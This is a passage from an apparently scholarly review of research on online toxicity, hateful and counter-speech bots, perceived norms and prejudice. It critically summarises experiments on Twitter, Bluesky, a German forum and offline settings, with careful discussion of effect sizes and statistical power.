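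Hiding toxic posts may harm the people it is supposed to protect. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar six-week experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 664 users in the analysis. Among users from whom the extension hid toxic posts, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD and loneliness by 0.34 SD. A second group, from whom the extension hid posts at random, showed no such harm. The 2022 experiment had no such group, so it does not show whether some of its effects came from hiding posts of any kind. The harm was larger for people who saw more posts from personal contacts. Removing bots might therefore do less harm than removing abusive friends, though nobody has tested this.

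### How much could bots add?

The experiment allows a rough estimate of what removing hateful bots would do. Hiding toxic posts cut users' exposure to them by 73 percent and users' own toxicity by about 26 percent, or roughly 0.35 percent for each 1 percent cut in exposure. Bots wrote 11 percent of the hateful tweets in the Arabic sample. If they write the same share of the hate people see, and toxicity falls in proportion to exposure, removing them would lower people's own toxicity by about 4 percent (0.35 × 11). The same calculation with the experiment's confidence interval gives a range of about 1 to 6.5 percent.

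There are several reasons why 4 percent could be too low:

- The extension did not work on phones, and participants said they did only about 60 percent of their Twitter browsing on a desktop. If their phone feeds were equally toxic, total exposure fell by about 44 percent rather than 73. Twitter's 25 percent fall in users' own toxicity would then imply that removing bots cuts it by about 6 percent.
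- People who write less hate also expose others to less of it. Let h be the final fall in human toxicity. Exposure falls by the bots' 11 percent plus h times the remaining 89 percent, so h = 0.35 × (0.11 + 0.89h), which gives h = 0.056, or 5.6 percent.
- The 11 percent counts only tweets that bots wrote. Bots also retweet hateful posts by people, and removing the bots would remove those copies too.

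The effect could also be smaller. The Arabic bots seldom replied to anyone, whereas much of what the extension hid was comments and replies, which are more likely to provoke an answer. Readers may pay less attention to a bot than to a person. The linear assumption may also be wrong. In Kalra's experiment, sharing fell by less than exposure, and the estimate for sharing was under 2 percent. If people want a certain amount of toxic material, they can partly make up for a small cut by paying more attention to what is left.

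The least certain input is the bots' share of what people see, which nobody has measured. If that share were 2 percent, the estimate would fall to 0.7 percent, and if it were 30 percent, the estimate would rise to about 10 percent. An estimate of a few percent is a reasonable guess for a platform like Twitter in 2019, but not for one where bots had become much more common or more persuasive.

### Results that point elsewhere

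Controlled experiments on comment threads mostly support contagion, but the evidence is thin. In *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues could pool only two studies of whether seeing online hate leads people to write more of it. Three other studies are harder to reconcile with contagion.

In *Exposure to Online Hateful Content and Users’ Engagement*, Corbu, Buturoiu and colleagues (2024) found that seeing hate speech made people less willing to join in. They showed 978 Romanian internet users an invented Facebook post about the Roma minority, illiteracy and state benefits. The wording had four levels, from neutral to extremely offensive, and three visible comments either defended Roma people or disparaged them. A control group of 101 saw the neutral post with no comments. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to like the post,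 share it or add a negative comment about Roma people. The average was 2.52 in the control group and 1.91 among those who saw hate speech followed by hostile comments. Hateful posts also did not make people more willing to defend Roma people, for instance by reporting the post or signing a petition.

Corbu and colleagues call this a silencing effect, but the measure makes it hard to interpret. Liking the post meant liking a neutral sentence in the control group but publicly endorsing slurs in the hate speech groups. People could become less willing to do that even if the slurs had made them more hostile. Participants were also only stating their intentions in a survey, and the researchers acknowledge that people may not admit they would spread hate. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues instead recorded what people wrote, on any subject, for weeks. A shocking post could put people off that conversation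 while a steady supply of milder abuse makes them ruder in others.

A 2025 panel study, which followed the same people over time, found that those who encountered hate speech more often also intervened against it more often. Rinat Meerson, one of the researchers, told Barr, who described the study for the University of Vienna, that "many users respond actively and directly" through comments, reports or private messages. This is a correlation, and intervening could be the cause, since people who argue with hateful users will get more hateful replies. The finding does not contradict the extension experiment, because a furious answer to a racist may score as toxic. The drop in toxicity when the extension hid abusive posts may therefore partly have been a drop in counter-speech.

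Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders design feeds. A team led by William Brady recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One showed the newest posts first, one favoured posts likely to get reactions, as the feeds on X and Facebook do, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users. Compared with the newest-first feed, the reaction-driven feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. It also showed more toxic political posts, but it did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

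This is evidence against a large effect, but with about 670 people per feed, the trial could easily miss a small one. Given how wide the intervals were in the extension experiment, it would probably not detect a change of 4 percent. The two experiments also changed exposure differently. The extension removed most toxic text of every sort from people's desktop feeds, while the Bluesky team changed the mix of posts. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly anyone in the trial engaged with toxic content at all. If contagion mainly affects people who already have very toxic feeds, as the extension experiment suggests, an average over 2,000 mostly well-behaved users could hide it.

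The Bluesky feeds did change what people believed about each other. Users of the reaction-driven feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than it was. They also misjudged their network's tolerance of toxic posts, but the two accounts of the trial disagree on how. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated it, and Brady suggests they had seen so much criticism of toxic posts that they concluded such posts were unwelcome. Northwestern University's account quotes Brady as saying they overestimated it, but it also calls the result unexpected, which fits the Kellogg version better.

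## Perceived norms and the expression of prejudice

In the Bluesky trial, the reaction-driven feed changed what users believed about the people around them without clearly changing what they posted. Social psychologists studied the link between such beliefs and prejudice long before social media, and Albadi and colleagues drew on their work when they asked about tolerant bots. Most of the classic experiments took place offline, with students, and none used a bot. But they test whether changing a perceived norm reduces prejudice, a step on which tolerant bots would depend.

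### Attitude, norm and expression

Suppose a man dislikes Roma people but says nothing about it at work because he believes his colleagues would think badly of anyone who insulted Roma people. His dislike is a private attitude, and his belief about his colleagues is a perceived norm. If he then hears two colleagues laugh at a joke about Roma people, he may start telling such jokes himself. His perceived norm and public expression would then have changed, but he would dislike Roma people no more than before.

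White and Crandall (2022) describe the justification-suppression model, which Crandall and Eshleman proposed in 2003 to explain how prejudice comes to be expressed. The model starts with genuine prejudice, an unmanaged negative feeling toward a group that people partly want to express. Social norms, institutional rules and personal principles lead people to suppress this feeling, while justifications make it easier to express. Other people see only what is expressed. A counter-speech bot could therefore reduce hateful posts by strengthening suppression, without changing the feeling. Attitudes may sometimes change too. According to the review *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, norms can change behaviour by changing attitudes, or without people ever coming to agree with the norms.

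### Hearing one person object

Blanchard, Crandall and colleagues (1994), in *Condemning and Condoning Racism*, tested how hearing one person's opinion of racism affects the opinions others express. They asked white participants on three campuses for their reactions to racism, at a time when racial harassment of students was a current issue. Before answering, some participants heard an accomplice posing as another volunteer condemn racism, others heard the accomplice condone it, and a control group heard no opinion. Compared with the control group, participants gave more strongly antiracist answers after hearing racism condemned and weaker ones after hearing it condoned. It made no difference whether the accomplice was White or Black, or whether participants answered publicly or privately. Blanchard, Lilly and Vaughn had found the same pattern in two earlier experiments, *Reducing the Expression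 of Racial Prejudice* (1991), in which the number of people voicing the opinion also made no difference.

The private answers matter because a person who only wants to avoid disapproval has less reason to conform when nobody is listening. But participants were still answering a researcher minutes later, so their answers don't establish that their feelings had changed.

Zitek and Hebl (2007), in *The role of social norm clarity in the influenced expression of prejudice*, tested whether the effect lasts and whether it depends on the target. An experimenter approached women on a university campus one at a time, and an accomplice posing as a passerby joined in. The experimenter read out five statements about discrimination against one of five groups, and the women rated their agreement aloud from 1 to 7. The accomplice either answered first, giving the most or least prejudiced answer every time,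 or wrote her answers down so the participant did not hear them. Each encounter took less than two minutes.

Average prejudice among the 270 women was 2.01 for those who heard the accomplice condemn discrimination, 3.87 for those who heard her condone it, and 3.14 for those who did not hear her opinion. When 206 of them answered the same questions by email a month later, the gap between the "condone" and "condemn" groups had shrunk from 1.86 points to 0.53, a little over a quarter of its original size.

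The table gives this gap for each target. Clarity is how strongly a separate group from the same university believed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that there was a correct way to respond to the statements.

| Target of the statements | Clarity of the norm | Gap at once | Gap a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 5.77 | 1.22 | −0.23 |
| Gay people | 4.95 | 1.54 | 0.78 |
| Obese people | 4.76 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
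| Racists | 4.31 | 1.80 | 0.08 |
| Ex-convicts | 3.52 | 2.80 | 0.98 |

The accomplice had the most influence on statements about ex-convicts, where people were least sure what they were supposed to say. Zitek and Hebl report a correlation of 0.94 between how unclear the norm was and how much influence the accomplice had. But that correlation is based on only five groups, and they estimated the influence for each group by comparing two sets of 12 to 21 women.

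Two details are discouraging for tolerant bots. When the women rated two new statements a month later, those who had heard the accomplice condone discrimination gave more prejudiced answers than the control group (3.13 against 2.65), while those who had heard her condemn it (2.61) scored about the same as the control group. For ex-convicts, too, only the condoning accomplice's influence was still detectable after a month.

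A clear norm against prejudice may limit the harm, however. Hearing the accomplice condone discrimination against Black people did not significantly increase prejudice against them. Zitek and Hebl also describe 1996 experiments in which Monteith, Deneen and Tooman could make people's answers about Black people and gay men less prejudiced but not more so, which they attributed to a strong norm against prejudice. The 2007 result only weakly supports this. The increase was 0.26 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so the true increase could be zero or as large as the 0.63 points found for gay people.

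If clarity does matter, both hateful and tolerant bots would have the most influence where people are unsure what is acceptable. A norm may also clearly favour hostility. In the Arabic sample, most of the tweets that mentioned Jews were hateful, so a tolerant bot posting among those users might face a norm of hostility as settled as the norm against racism on an American campus.

### Hearing what most people think

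A bot could also report what a whole group believes. Stangor, Sechrist and Jost (2001) tested the effect of such information in *Changing racial beliefs by providing consensus information*. They asked European American participants to estimate other people's beliefs about African Americans, then told them that those people held different beliefs. According to Zitek and Hebl, the participants were students and the feedback concerned the majority at their university. Participants who were told that their peers held more favourable stereotypes than they had guessed made their own more favourable, and those who were told the opposite generally made theirs less favourable. The change was larger when the information came from participants' own group, and it persisted a week later in a seemingly unrelated session.

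In a third experiment, Stangor and colleagues told participants that others agreed with their racial stereotypes. These participants then resisted later attempts to change their minds. Bots that applaud a prejudiced person might therefore make the prejudice harder to change, even if they don't make the person more hateful. An experiment that only counts new hateful posts would not detect this effect.

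Crandall, Eshleman and O'Brien (2002) compared prejudice with perceived norms across 105 groups, including Black people, feminists, lazy people and drunk drivers. As Crandall and White describe the study in the magazine Undark, one set of participants rated their own feelings toward each group, and a separate set rated how acceptable it was to feel negatively about it. Averaged by group, the two ratings matched almost perfectly.

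The match between perceived norms and average prejudice can't establish that norms cause prejudice. If nearly everyone dislikes drunk drivers, people will correctly conclude that disliking them is acceptable, so prejudice could be shaping the perceived norm instead. Averaging also hides differences between individuals. Two people could feel very differently about feminists even if the average feeling matches the norm exactly.

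Days before the 2016 US presidential election, Crandall and White surveyed 200 supporters of Donald Trump and 200 of Hillary Clinton. Half rated their own feelings toward various groups from 0 to 100, and the other half rated how acceptable it was to say negative things about those groups. About 86 percent answered again after Trump won. Both sets of supporters now thought negative remarks were more acceptable about groups that Trump's campaign had disparaged, such as Muslims and immigrants, though their own reported hostility had fallen slightly. Ratings did not change for groups the campaign had not disparaged, such as alcoholics and Canadians, so a general shift in how people used the scales is unlikely to explain the results.

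The perceived norm and the private attitude thus moved in opposite directions within a few weeks. Hostility may have fallen because people saw themselves as mild compared with a country that suddenly seemed harsher. The survey did not measure what people went on to say, so it could not show whether the new norm led to more public expression of prejudice.

### A soap opera and an election

*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) reports a year-long field experiment in Rwanda, which was still recovering from the 1994 genocide. Paluck randomly assigned communities to listen to one of two radio soap operas. One followed two fictional communities in conflict and carried messages about prejudice, violence and trauma, and the other was about health. Compared with the health programme, the reconciliation programme changed listeners' perceptions of social norms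 and their behaviour in matters such as intermarriage, open dissent, trust and cooperation, but it did little to change their personal beliefs. Paluck recommends prioritising the communication of norms over attempts to change beliefs.

Paluck's soap opera experiment is the best evidence that a message can change norms and behaviour outside a laboratory, and it suggests that the answer to half of Albadi and colleagues' question is a partial no. If tolerant bots worked as the soap opera did, people might behave better toward other religious groups without changing their beliefs about them much. The comparison is generous to bots. The story lasted a year, whereas a bot's reply takes seconds to read. Paluck also found signs that group discussion helped the programme to work, and people scrolling alone have no neighbours to discuss a reply with. Because Paluck assigned whole communities, the experiment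 had far fewer independent units than listeners.

*From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), by Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, is the second field case and concerns norms that weaken. It used Trump's rise to study when people are willing to express xenophobic views in public. The online experiment had 1,600 participants, according to the American Economic Association's *Mainstreaming the extreme* (2020). They could earn money by agreeing to a donation to an anti-immigrant organisation. Some expected their choice to be anonymous, and others expected the surveyor to see it.

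This design separates attitude from expression. Suppose, for example, that 50 percent of people accept the offer in private and 30 percent accept it when observed. The 50 percent measures how many people are willing to support the cause, and the 20-point difference measures how many hold back for fear of disapproval. Bursztyn and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept when they expected to be observed. The difference disappeared when participants came to see Trump as more popular, either because the researchers had given them information about his popularity or because he had won the election.

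In another experiment, participants played a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. They judged a person less harshly for publicly expressing a political view they disliked if most people around that person held the same view. They were not similarly lenient toward someone who held the view privately. Speakers therefore have good reason to expect milder treatment when a hateful view looks popular.

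Astroturfing accounts try to make a view look popular, so this experiment is the closest of the offline studies to the worry about hateful bots. It also suggests that bots could increase hate without persuading anyone, by convincing people who already hold a view that they can safely say it. But an election is a very credible signal that everyone hears about at the same time, while a few hundred hateful tweets are not very credible and don't reach everyone at once.

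### Where people learn the norm, and what a bot can supply

People seldom know how many others share a view. Tankard and Paluck (2016), in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, argue that people infer this from individuals' behaviour, summary information about a group and signals from institutions. The resulting beliefs rarely match how people behave, and they also differ between observers. In *Norms of prejudice*, White respondents expected "most people" to disapprove of anti-White statements more strongly than non-White respondents expected, by about 0.16 SD.

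A bot can most easily imitate an individual, and if it passes for an ordinary user, readers will see its slur or rebuke as one more person's conduct. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, apply the same reasoning to a German online forum, where newcomers could learn from earlier comments what is acceptable. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a bot's conduct still serves as an example when readers know or suspect that it is a bot.

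Summary information is nearly as easy to fake. Software can inflate like counts, repost counts and trending hashtags, which all summarise what a crowd has done. A bot can also state a summary in words, as the researchers did in the experiments on peers' beliefs. An honest bot could do this with real survey results, without pretending to be a person. But it would need a favourable majority to report, which some communities lack.

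Institutions are the hardest source of norms for a bot to imitate because their signals depend on authority. The Association for Psychological Science cites the US Supreme Court's legalisation of same-sex marriage, after which Paluck found that perceptions of norms had changed. A bot cannot issue a court ruling, but an institution can use one to send its own signals, as when a platform's automated account announces that the platform has removed a post for breaking its rules. An impostor could copy such a notice, but the platform can expose it more easily than it can expose a bot posing as a stranger.

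Tankard and Paluck add that influence depends on a person's relationship to the source, which fits the finding that information about participants' own group had a stronger effect. A bot that scolds users from outside their community should therefore influence them less than one that appears to belong to it. The Association for Psychological Science also describes work by Paluck and colleagues in 56 New Jersey middle schools, where programmes aimed at selected students reduced conflict among their classmates. Those students already had a place in the school's social life, whereas a new account with no followers has no such place in an online community.

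### Tests online

Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tried to activate norms with a short message. They recruited 4,081 Americans and gave each a copy of a Facebook feed with 14 posts on subjects such as abortion, racism and gun control. Another 201 people had rated how hateful and abusive the posts were, which gave each post a harmfulness score from 0 to 10. A control group read no message. The other seven groups each read one before entering the feed, about what others do, what others approve of, the reader's own morals, cooling down, thinking carefully, empathy or reputation.

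None of the seven messages significantly changed engagement with harmful posts, measured as the sum of a user's reactions, comments and shares. On the most harmful posts, the researchers' model estimated 1.15 actions per ten posts in the control group and 1.14 among people told to consider what others would do. On the most harmless posts, the estimates were 1.65 and 2.77, an increase of 68 percent. The message about approval raised likes on harmless posts from 1.27 to 2.16 per ten posts.

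The planned test for the message about what others do was statistically significant, but this could easily mislead a reader. The test measured whether the difference in engagement between that group and the control group shrank as posts became more harmful. It did shrink, because the message increased engagement with harmless posts and had no effect on engagement with the most harmful ones. Celadin and colleagues argue that this is still useful, since ranking algorithms promote popular posts and more activity on harmless ones could push harmful ones down. They may be right, but the control group read no message, so some of the increase may have come from reading any instruction to take part thoughtfully.

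The message's wording may explain the lack of effect on harmful posts. It asked people to decide by "taking into account what you believe others would do" without telling them what others would do, so it could only remind them of whatever norm they already perceived. Stangor and colleagues, by contrast, gave participants new information. Prentice and Paluck, in *Engineering social change using social norms*, criticize such interventions more broadly for treating norms as facts to put in a simple message and neglecting the group processes that give norms their force.

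The measure is also crude, because it counts an angry reaction to a racist post the same as sharing it. The norm messages seemed to increase angry reactions and most messages seemed to reduce comments, though neither trend was statistically significant. Celadin and colleagues chose their sample size by budget and did not calculate beforehand how small an effect it could detect. The intervals around the two figures for the most harmful posts run from about 0.7 to 1.6 actions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

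Even if reminders of a norm do little, hateful comments might still change what people think the norm is. Schäfer, Sülflow and Reiners tested this in *Hate Speech as an Indicator for the State of the Society*. In late 2019 they showed 920 German-speaking Facebook users a news post about either Muslims or a gay pride event, followed by eight comments, of which none, two or six were hateful. Participants then estimated what share of Facebook users, and of society, held negative attitudes toward the group.

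Hateful comments did not raise participants' estimates of the share of society with negative attitudes toward Muslims or gay people. For Muslims, the estimate was 42.0 percent among participants who saw no hateful comments and 41.5 percent among those who saw some. The reported test suggests that an increase of more than about 4 points is unlikely. For gay people, the estimate was slightly lower among those who saw hateful comments, at 35.5 percent compared with 39.3 percent.

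This is a problem for the idea that a few hateful bots make a whole society look hateful. The researchers suggest that participants already knew about online hate and had taken it into account. Even those who saw no hateful comments guessed far above the survey figures the researchers cite, about 25 percent for Muslims and 12 percent for gay people. The number of comments may also matter. Schäfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which two comments did not affect perceived opinion, but ten changed what readers thought internet users believed.

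They also asked only how many people hold negative attitudes, whereas Crandall and White asked how acceptable it is to voice them. Readers of a hateful thread could conclude that people now get away with saying they dislike Muslims without changing their estimate of how many people do, and the study did not measure this.

Seeing hateful comments may have affected attitudes. Participants who already disliked Muslims agreed more strongly with statements opposing new mosques and supporting a headscarf ban in public institutions if they had seen such comments. One of the three statements about gay people showed a similar pattern. The researchers had planned to combine the statements into a single score but found them too inconsistent, so these are exploratory results from three of the six statements. The sample also included few people with negative attitudes, which makes the pattern uncertain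 but could mean that the study understated the effect in the wider population.

Soral and colleagues (2018) propose that hate speech can increase prejudice by making people less sensitive to offensive language, without changing perceived norms. The International Society for Research on Aggression summarises their three studies in *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*. In a survey of 1,007 adults, those who often encountered hate speech were less sensitive to offensive language and more prejudiced. In a laboratory experiment, exposure reduced sensitivity and made participants less willing to accept members of minorities in their close environment. In a survey of 682 adolescents, reduced sensitivity, rather than a feeling that society's rules no longer applied, explained the link between exposure and prejudice.

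Desensitisation means that people mind hate less after repeated exposure to it. If this is the main way hateful posts do harm, removing them would help more than a bot that tells people how many others disapprove of hate. The experiment is the strongest evidence for desensitisation, because the survey results could also arise if people who are already prejudiced see more hate and mind it less. However, in the browser-extension experiment, hiding most toxic text for six weeks did not make users any more likely to call comments toxic. Hate speech may reduce people's sensitivity in a way that ordinary rudeness does not, or sensitivity may take longer to return than to fade.

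### Weak points and replies

Many of these experiments measured people's answers within minutes. The longer follow-ups came after a week for information about peers and after a month for the accomplice, whose effect had mostly gone by then. A long-running study of a large number of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison partly fills this gap. Students reported valuing diversity but kept their distance from marginalised classmates because they worried about putting themselves forward. Brauer, one of the researchers, says the intervention is changing perceptions and experiences on both sides, and "possibly the behavior". Later work still had to establish whether students treat one another differently. Bots could repeat a message for months at almost no cost, so they might still be useful even if the effect of one encounter fades, but a repeated message may also lose its force.

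The small samples are a more serious concern. The accomplice study had fewer than two dozen women in each cell, and small experiments tend to produce exaggerated results when researchers publish mainly the ones that work. The basic finding did recur on three campuses in 1994 and again in 2007, although several of the early studies shared some researchers. The finding that information about peers changes stereotypes has held up less uniformly. Rahimi and Strube found that students were more likely to adopt their peers' reported views if they identified strongly with their group, believed that others respected it and had an unclear sense of themselves.

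Celadin and colleagues did not find the effect they had predicted on harmful posts, and Schäfer and colleagues did not find the effect they had predicted on perceived opinion. Both teams had registered their hypotheses in advance, so the older effects may have been inflated. But the older experiments also used a stronger treatment, since a person standing beside the participant, or news about the participant's own university, is harder to ignore than a paragraph of instructions or a stranger's comment under a news story.

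Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Zitek and Hebl reply that suspicious participants in conformity studies usually conform less, and that their email a month later asked the women how they felt at that moment. Women who remembered their earlier answers might still have repeated them, but that could not explain the effect on the two new statements.

Finally, people give up nothing by agreeing with a survey statement. The Rwandan experiment and the donation offer best address this problem, because the first recorded behaviour and the second put money at stake. Neither recorded what people write online, where writers can be anonymous and their readers are often strangers.

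## What people write after reading hateful comments

In an experiment published in 2018, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter recorded what people wrote to strangers under an invented username. They built a German discussion forum and, on 4 and 5 August 2016, paid 180 people from a crowd-work website three euros each to take part. Each participant went through nine pages, each showing a picture about feminism, gay and transgender rights, refugees and multiculturalism, or poverty, with a short thread of comments underneath. Participants had to add their own comment to each page before moving on.

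Real people had written the comments in the threads during earlier trial sessions. Raters had sorted them as friendly, neutral or hostile, and software picked a new selection for each participant. Participants did not see what the others wrote, so they could not influence one another.

### Four versions of a thread

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of thread. The mixed thread contained friendly, neutral and hostile comments. A second version left out the hostile comments, with no notice that anything had been removed. A third showed only friendly comments. The fourth kept the hostile comments but added replies condemning them, such as "this is a prejudiced judgment".

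Three raters who did not know which thread a participant had seen then scored each new comment from 1 (very friendly toward the group in the picture) to 9 (very hostile), and the researchers averaged their scores. A comment from someone who disliked passionate kissing in public but didn't mind a kiss scored 5, and one from someone who would not tolerate gay men, least of all in public, scored 9. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

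| Thread | Comments shown | People | Average hostility | Comments scoring 7 or more | People who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 2 friendly, 2 neutral, 2 hostile | 47 | 4.63 | 24 | 11 |
| Hate removed | 2 friendly, 2 neutral | 46 | 0.39 lower | 4 | 3 |
| Only friendly | 3 friendly | 42 | 0.40 lower | 15 | 8 |
| Hate answered | 1 friendly, 1 neutral, 2 hostile, 2 replies condemning them | 45 | 0.14 lower | 18 | 11 |

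Removing the hostile comments lowered average hostility by 0.39 points (95 percent interval about 0.10 to 0.68), roughly a third of a standard deviation. Showing only friendly comments did no better than removing the hostile ones. Condemning the hostile comments lowered the average by 0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

The raters also marked whether each comment contained a slur, a negative stereotype, a call for violence or something similar. In the researchers' model, the chance of such a comment was 16 percent in the mixed thread and 6 percent where they had removed the hate. Condemning the hate did not reduce this chance. The raters agreed much less on this measure (an alpha of 0.40), so the hostility score is more reliable.

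Removing hostile comments lowered hostility by 0.64 points in threads about refugees but by almost nothing in the thread about poverty. The researchers warn that the experiment was too small to compare topics properly.

### Removing hate or answering it

Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter designed the threads to separate two kinds of norm. Readers of a thread with the hate removed see a forum where nobody writes that way, which is a descriptive norm. Readers who see hateful comments followed by rebukes learn that some people write that way but others disapprove, which is an injunctive norm. Only removing the hate clearly lowered hostility, so the researchers suggest that people commenting online respond more to what others do than to what others approve of.

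This would be bad news for counter-speech bots, which can't delete other people's posts and can only reply to them or add their own. But the experiment's design put the replies at a disadvantage in several ways. To keep the thread with rebukes at six comments, the researchers dropped one friendly and one neutral comment. Setting aside the rebukes, half of its comments were hostile, compared with a third in the mixed thread. The rebukes therefore had to make up for a worse descriptive norm before they could do any good.

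The researchers point out that the rebukes were rather hostile, which may have made it less clear how people were supposed to behave. They add that participants could not expect to be rebuked themselves, because nobody replied to anything they wrote. On Twitter, by contrast, a person who posts a slur can be reprimanded directly.

A bot promoting tolerance would leave the hateful comments in place and add friendly ones around them. None of the four threads was set up this way. An experiment with two hostile comments among, say, eight friendly ones would have tested this.

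Removing hateful comments may also work for reasons unrelated to norms, because it leaves readers with no insults to copy or get angry about. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter argue that simple copying doesn't explain the effect, since people who saw only friendly comments still wrote 15 very hostile ones. But one person wrote seven of those 15, and the difference between this group and the people who saw the thread with hateful comments removed disappears when the researchers compare people rather than comments.

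### What 45 people per group can detect

The standard error of the difference between two groups was about 0.16 points. Experimenters usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and for that the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

2.8 × 0.16 ≈ 0.45 points

The experiment could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than the one it found for removing hate. If condemning hate truly lowered hostility by 0.14 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in seven. Detecting that effect reliably would take about ten times as many people, or roughly 460 per group.

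The interval for the effect of condemning hate on average hostility runs from a fall of 0.45 points to a rise of 0.17, which includes the estimated effect of removing hate. The conclusion about norms depends on comparing the two directly. Removing hate lowered average hostility by 0.25 points more than condemning it did, but the interval runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.56, so the two may work equally well on this measure.

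The very hostile comments are stronger evidence for removal. Three of the 46 people who saw no hate wrote one, compared with 11 of the 45 who saw hate condemned. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is based on the 14 people who wrote such comments.

### After two terrorist attacks

In July 2016, two Islamist attacks struck Germany within a week. On 18 July a 17-year-old attacked passengers with an axe on a train heading to Würzburg, and on 24 July a man blew himself up in Ansbach, injuring several people. *The breakdown of antiracist norms* (Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter, 2020) used the timing as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control supplies the treatment. The researchers had collected comments from 139 people in their forum before the attacks, and they collected comments from another 135 afterwards.

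Participants saw the mixed thread, the thread with hate removed, or the thread with only friendly comments. The researchers compared comments about refugees, whom many Germans linked to the attacks, with comments about gender rights, which were unrelated to the attacks. This time 577 people from the same crowd-work population rated the comments.

Hostility toward refugees was 0.56 points higher after the attacks among people who saw the mixed thread, but did not change among people who saw no hateful comments. Hostility in comments about gender rights rose by 0.23 points in the mixed thread, which could be chance.

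The argument is that the attacks may well have turned some people against refugees, but this should have happened equally in all three groups because people were randomly assigned to threads. If private attitudes alone determined what people wrote, hostility would have risen in all three. It rose only where other people's hateful comments were visible, so seeing those comments must have affected whether people voiced what they felt.

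The design is clever, but the statistics are weaker than this summary suggests. The argument depends on the rise in the mixed thread being larger than the change in the other two, and neither difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.11 for the thread with hate removed and 0.054 for the friendly one). The difference between refugees and gender rights also falls just short (p = 0.063). Different people commented before and after the attacks, so some of the change could be a difference between two small samples.

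The 2018 and 2020 studies very probably share participants, so the 2020 study is not a second, independent test of removing hate. The 2018 experiment took place eleven days after the Ansbach attack, and its three groups without rebukes had 47, 46 and 42 members. Their total, 135, is also the number of people in the 2020 study's second wave. If these are the same people, the 2018 result describes what Germans wrote in the aftermath of two attacks. Before the attacks, hostility toward refugees did not differ significantly among people who read the three threads. Removing hate may therefore help most soon after news events that give people a reason to voice it.

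On Twitter such effects are usually short. *Hostility on Twitter in the Aftermath of Terror Attacks* (2024) found that an attack's influence on hostile tweets fades after about seven days. It also found that hostility rises both because the same users tweet differently and because different users start tweeting. The forum mostly rules out the second source, since everyone who took part had to comment. A rise still visible eleven days later would be unusually long-lasting compared with those on Twitter, which is another reason to suspect that the two waves of participants differed in other ways.

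### Who changed

Most people in the mixed thread did not start writing hate after the attacks. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter compared comments at each percentile of hostility before and after the attacks, and found that those at the 80th and 90th percentiles had become more than a point more hostile, about twice the average change. Friendly and moderate comments changed much less. Among participants who saw no hate, the most extreme comments became rarer after the attacks.

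In *Uncovering hidden opinions*, Álvarez-Benjumea (2022) tested more directly who responds to hateful comments. Participants joined a forum about immigration, where some saw xenophobic comments and others did not. The more hateful content people saw, the more hateful their own comments were. The people most likely to hold anti-immigrant views accounted for most of the effect. Álvarez-Benjumea calls this an emboldening effect, in which prejudiced people hold back until someone else says something offensive.

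This fits the donation experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, in which people were more willing to openly support an anti-immigrant group once they thought its views were popular. If hateful bots have the same effect, they would mainly lead people to express prejudice they already have, though the targets would still see more abuse.

People can also act on a hidden opinion through a donation. Álvarez Benjumea's doctoral thesis, *The Spreading of Hostility* (2019), describes a forum of this kind in which 2,283 participants went through five pages of comments about refugees. In one group, the number of xenophobic comments grew with each page until they made up nine of the 15 comments a person had read. The other group saw none. At a randomly chosen point, the researchers offered to donate one euro, at no cost to the participant, either to the anti-immigration party Alternative for Germany (AfD)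 or to Pro Asyl, which supports refugees. Each participant heard about only one of the two.

Sixteen percent accepted the donation to the AfD and 62 percent the one to Pro Asyl, and seeing xenophobic comments changed neither figure overall. The chapter found neither a jump in support for the AfD once at least half of the comments were hateful nor a steady rise with each hateful comment. Men and women may have reacted in opposite ways. The share of women who accepted the AfD donation fell by about 11 percentage points after one xenophobic comment, while the share of men who did so rose somewhat after any number of them. Neither change was statistically significant, so it is only a possibility that hateful comments remind some readers of the norm the comments break.

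A free donation is a crude measure, because people can oppose immigration and still not want to fund the AfD. Still, the contrast with the 2022 article suggests that a thread can make people write more hateful comments without leading them to support an anti-immigrant cause.

### Bad moods and trolling

In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) make the broader claim that ordinary people will behave badly in the right circumstances. They define trolling as behaviour outside a community's accepted limits, including swearing, personal attacks and irrelevant posts, whether or not the writer meant to provoke anyone. Trolling overlaps with hate speech, but most of what they measured was not hate speech.

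The 667 American participants first took a five-minute quiz. Half got easy questions and half got hard ones, and everyone learned how their score compared with a supposed average of 8 out of 15. Average scores were 11.2 on the easy quiz and 1.9 on the hard one. A mood questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz had left people angrier, more tense and more tired.

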